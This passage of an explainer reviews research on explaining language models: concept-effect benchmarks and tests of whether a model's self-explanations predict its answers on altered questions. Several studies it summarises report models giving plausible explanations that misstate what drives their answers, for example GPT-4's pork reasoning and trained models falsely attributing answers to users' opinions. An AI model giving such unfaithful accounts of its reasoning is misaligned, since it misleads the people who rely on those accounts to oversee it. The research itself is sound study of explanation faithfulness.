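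The most successful method uses the internal representations of DeBERTa, a language model trained to predict the label, to find similar texts that have the desired concept value. One of the five explained models was also a DeBERTa trained on the same task. The method's order-faithfulness was 0.88 for that model and 0.70 for GPT-4o. Matching on concept probabilities scored almost as well for GPT-4o, at 0.68. Much of the method's lead may therefore come from DeBERTa's similarity to some of the explained models.

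Toker and colleagues also tested how well methods rank whole concepts by their average importance. The DeBERTa method again did best, at 0.85. ConceptSHAP with TCAV's concept vectors scored 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Why edits by a language model did well on one benchmark and badly on the other

Gat and colleagues (2023) had found that edits written by a language model predicted effects on CEBaB better than matching did. Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that people and language models edit texts in similar ways, and that CEBaB therefore measures how well a method imitates human editing. This is plausible, but we would also expect their edits to be similar if both had made the requested change properly.

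The two benchmarks also define the effect of a concept differently. CEBaB's editors hold the other aspects fixed, while LIBERTy includes every change that follows from the equations. In one LIBERTy example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care. Gemini 1.5 Pro edited the texts for the explanation method without access to the equations. Its prompt listed the concepts that might need to change, but it could not infer that this nurse should move to intensive care. Matching at least uses other texts from the same process, in which gender and department are related.

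The choice of prompt may also have slightly disadvantaged the edits. Toker and colleagues write that the prompt they used throughout was the best of four, but in their results a different prompt had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). The difference is too small to explain why the edits did so much worse than the best matching method.

### Replacing the human writers

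A generated dataset can have longer texts, more concepts and known relationships between those concepts. The reference effects are also exact for the process that produced the texts, with no variation between writers. Toker and colleagues argue that this process needn't resemble the real world, because an explanation has to be faithful only to the model. But a concept's total effect also depends on how the concepts influence one another, as in the example of beds and the colour blue, and in a generated dataset invented equations determine those influences.

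GPT-4o also changes more than the equations require. In one printed pair, the only variable that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, which rises from low to medium, but the new statement adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. It also contains the phrase "My medium socioeconomic background", which few real applicants would write. The benchmark counts these additions as effects of the change in status, but someone studying how signs of social class in real applications affect a classifier would have to treat them as errors.

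Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They found 94% of the intended concept values overall, but only 85% in the CV dataset. They also rated 312 pairs on how likely it was that the same person could have written both texts if only the listed concepts had changed, and the average rating was 4.44 out of 5. So the pairs seem plausible to readers, but a classifier may react to differences that readers consider unimportant.

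Human edits could help interpret some of the results. Toker and colleagues report that proprietary language models react much less to demographic concepts, and suspect that developers trained the models to do so. Yet in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to a change of race than any of the other four models did. In that dataset, race influences the department a nurse works in, and GPT-4o reacted more to department than to any other concept. Its apparent sensitivity to race may therefore be mostly a reaction to the department. Having people change only the nurse's race in the same interviews would show how much of the effect remained.

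## Predicting a language model's answers from its explanation

The methods scored on edited reviews explain a model from the outside. A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer, and the reason it gives usually applies to other questions too. If that reason really determines the answer, a reader should be able to predict how the model will answer those other questions. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability and test it in four steps:

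1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers, or another language model, alter the question.
3. A reader, who can be a person or another model, uses the explanation to predict the answer to the altered question.
4. The researchers put the altered question to the first model and compare its answer with the prediction.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) introduced this test for free-text explanations. In the paper's example, GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. Its explanation is that bacon is pork, which people don't commonly eat in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country. By the same reasoning, pork belly should also be hard to find there, but GPT-4 answers "no" when asked about it. The explanation is factually correct and sounds convincing, yet it gives readers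 a false idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

A single mismatch like this is weak evidence because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If GPT-4 answered "no" about pork belly only once in ten runs, its explanation would still predict most of its answers. Asking each question several times would show how often the explanation and the answers disagree.

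### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues score an explanation on the altered questions for which it implies an answer:

precision = share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of these questions

Suppose a reader finds that an explanation implies an answer to six of ten altered questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six. Precision is then 5/6, or 0.83. Generality depends on how varied the six questions are. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions. The two measures were practically uncorrelated in the study, so neither can replace the other.

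Readers don't always agree on what an explanation implies. In one case, a model compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because that question can be answered by the same comparison. Others disagreed, because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks.

To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues told annotators to judge whether an answer follows logically from the explanation and the original answer. Annotators had to follow the explanation where it was relevant and fill gaps with common knowledge. For example, because pigs are omnivores, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, while "Omnivores can eat meat" leaves that question open.

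Three annotators, who had all passed a qualification exam, judged each altered question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50 for StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. It was only 0.27 for a task in which the model picks the better of two replies to a post. For that second task, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the reader when they calculated precision:

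| | GPT-3.5, reasoning before the answer | GPT-3.5, explanation after the answer | GPT-4, reasoning before | GPT-4, explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing the better reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and explanations written afterwards did not clearly differ in how much they revealed. The two models date from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

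The measure can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues had a model justify the answer it had not given, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But the study did not test how well people could predict the models' answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly. If they did equally well on the altered ones, someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the correct answer would have scored almost as well as the annotators.

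Annotators also rated how plausible each explanation was. Among the four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision had a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02. The ratings were noisy, with a correlation of about 0.38 between annotators, but this much noise would not hide a strong relationship. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more precise.

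### Twenty-eight people predict a robot

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) added the missing comparison by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions both before and after seeing its explanations. The instructions called GPT-4 a "robot" and asked participants to predict its answer, not give their own.

The study used 50 questions from StrategyQA, each with seven altered versions. Language models wrote three of the versions freely, and the other four followed fixed rules. One rule replaced a key term, so a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car became one about a sports car. Another changed a quantifier, such as "all birds" to "some birds".

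| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With 100 predictions per row, the overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Whether this is more than chance depends on how many predictions people changed. If they changed 100, about 57 of the changes were improvements and 43 were mistakes, which could easily happen by chance. Yet the explanations made people much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Because accuracy hardly improved, the paper has only weak evidence for its claim that the explanations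 help people predict better.

Participants' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it contained a criterion that also applied to the altered question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible students free or cheaper lunches, and a participant inferred that few students are guaranteed lunch. An explanation can also mislead through a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer. The paper's example is a participant who expected GPT-4 to call police work dangerous because it had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

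Language models acting as readers gained much more than the human participants did. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But the models could apparently decline to guess, whereas the human participants had to guess every time. Before seeing explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on yes-or-no questions with added background facts, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that refusals counted as errors. Part of its gain may therefore come from guessing more often.

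The model readers also tended to predict that the answer to the altered question would match the original. Explanations generally made them do this less, especially when the original answer was wrong.

### Highlighted evidence against written reasoning

Explanations other than a model's own account can also be written as text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, compared such accounts with feature attributions from a method that, like LIME, ranks parts of the input by how much changing them affects the output. The researchers put the top-ranked parts into fixed sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

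They explained three small open models from 2024, which answered questions about short passages. Each of the 1,204 test cases paired one question with another about the same passage. GPT-5-mini read the explanation for the first question and predicted the answer to the second. The average gains over predicting without an explanation were:

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
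| Chain of thought | 21.5 points |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
| The same attributions, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 |

The attributions rewritten as fluent prose did far worse than the most influential sentence in a fixed template, so fluent writing did not help. Isolated words gave the reader too little context. Unlike the two earlier studies, this one found a large advantage for chain of thought, probably because long reasoning about a passage often covers facts that are also needed to answer the second question.

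Much of that advantage therefore does not come from knowledge about the model. In one case, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". Given the chain of thought, which stated that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly changed its prediction to "no answer". But it could have got this information from a closer reading of the passage. When the researchers used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

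### A positive result on ordinary decisions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most tasks involved short descriptions of people, for instance predicting whether a patient has heart disease. The researchers selected real records that differed from the original in at most two features, rather than writing altered cases. This avoids the incoherent edits that a program can produce.

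Five language models acted as readers. Because a reader who is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, the normalised gain is 7 of the 25 possible percentage points, or 28%. All 18 models wrote explanations that helped on average, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain by task ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

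In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five readers to the wrong prediction, and found that this happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Some of those readers might also have been wrong without the explanation.

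Random variation between runs explains only part of the remaining errors. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues calculated the normalised gain of a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35%.

To test for privileged self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. (Gemma 3 and Gemini 3, both from Google, counted as separate families.) The normalised gain, originally between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so about nine tenths of it remained. The researchers see the consistent drop as evidence of such self-knowledge, but most of what helped the readers was a sensible reason for the answer, which another model could supply equally well.

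### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

A sensible reason is less useful when a model behaves strangely. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases with CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses. Most of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations. When CHIVE finds a case, an AI investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and the target model answers each version many times.

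In one case, a user asked for an explanation of code that included a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

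These experiments provide questions with known answers. A reader sees the conversation and a claim that a specific edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

Karvonen and colleagues first gave the reader, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that describe a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered.

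They then trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the investigator's reports as examples. Five language models, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, read the explanations and judged the claims. Explanations that the two models wrote before training made no difference. Those they wrote after training helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate.

The trained models wrote confident explanations with specific predictions that were often wrong. In a separate test, users added their own opinion to a question about a moral conflict. The smaller trained model, Qwen3-8B, attributed its answer to that opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where it had not.

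The same explanations can help weak readers and hurt strong ones. Suppose the explanations are right about 70% of the edits and every reader follows them. Every reader then scores 70%, which is better than a weak reader who would have scored 60% alone, but worse than a strong reader who would have scored 80%. The strong readers evidently trusted the explanations too much, since an ideal reader would ignore an explanation whenever the conversation itself was better evidence.

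The two studies tested different behaviour, which may be why this seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues, as Karvonen and colleagues also suggest. When a model classifies a patient from a short list of features, a reason that sounds sensible often predicts its other decisions. CHIVE selects behaviour because it is unexpected, so the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues' readers also saw the whole conversation, and the strongest could already predict well from that alone. Giving the same readers both sets of tasks would show how much each difference matters.

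The positive result therefore supports using explanations to predict a model's ordinary decisions. It gives less reason to rely on them when the model behaves strangely, which is when people would most want an explanation.

### Readers who don't need the explanation

All these gains depend on what the reader could have predicted without help. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 50%.

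On several datasets, however, readers scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. If a reader predicts all the classifier's correct outputs, a score of 70% requires it to predict 40% of the errors as well:

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The readers had no information about this classifier. They and the classifier probably misjudged the same ambiguous texts. Showing readers concepts, highlighted words or written reasons changed few of their predictions and raised their scores only slightly. The gains were clearest on texts with easily confused labels such as "anger" and "annoyance", where readers' unaided predictions were less accurate.

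A small gain can therefore also mean that the reader didn't need the explanation. Telling readers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives more specific instructions, including a warning that the model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer will not work. Readers still can't tell from this warning which mistakes the model makes.

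Another remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that readers have to learn from the explanation what each class means. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the classes are. They tested one that only linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon", and it beat every real concept-based method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

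They recommend including such an explanation as a control, using several readers, and testing more cases where the classifier makes mistakes. Their readers were fairly small models that did not reason step by step, so larger models may use explanations better. An explanation from another model, as in Mayne and colleagues' study, is also a useful control because it separates the effect of a generally sensible reason from the effect of information about the model in question.

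### When a model can stand in for a person

If another AI system will read the explanations in practice, for example to monitor a model's reasoning, a language model is the right reader to test. For claims about people, the best evidence in favour of a substitute comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured agreement on what an explanation implies:

| Cohen's kappa | Two people | Person and GPT-4 | Person and GPT-3.5 |
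|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing the better reply | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This result and the earlier evidence that models can judge whether a text fits a feature's description both support using GPT-4 for the narrow task of deciding what follows from a text. On the second task, though, people agreed with one another so little that matching their agreement is a low standard.

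On the different task of predicting what a model will do, a model reader in the January study agreed with people only 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with about 50% for random guessing. People gained only two percentage points from explanations, while the model readers gained 15 or more. The gains reported by Mayne, Karvonen and Poché and their colleagues, and in the June comparison, all come from model readers, so they are not evidence that people would gain as much.

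Before using a model in place of people, researchers should have both predict the answers to the same questions, with and without explanations, under the same rules about declining to guess. They should then compare how much the explanations improve accuracy for the model and for people, as well as comparing individual predictions. A model could agree with people on 90% of the questions both with and without explanations, and still gain ten percentage points from explanations that don't help people at all.
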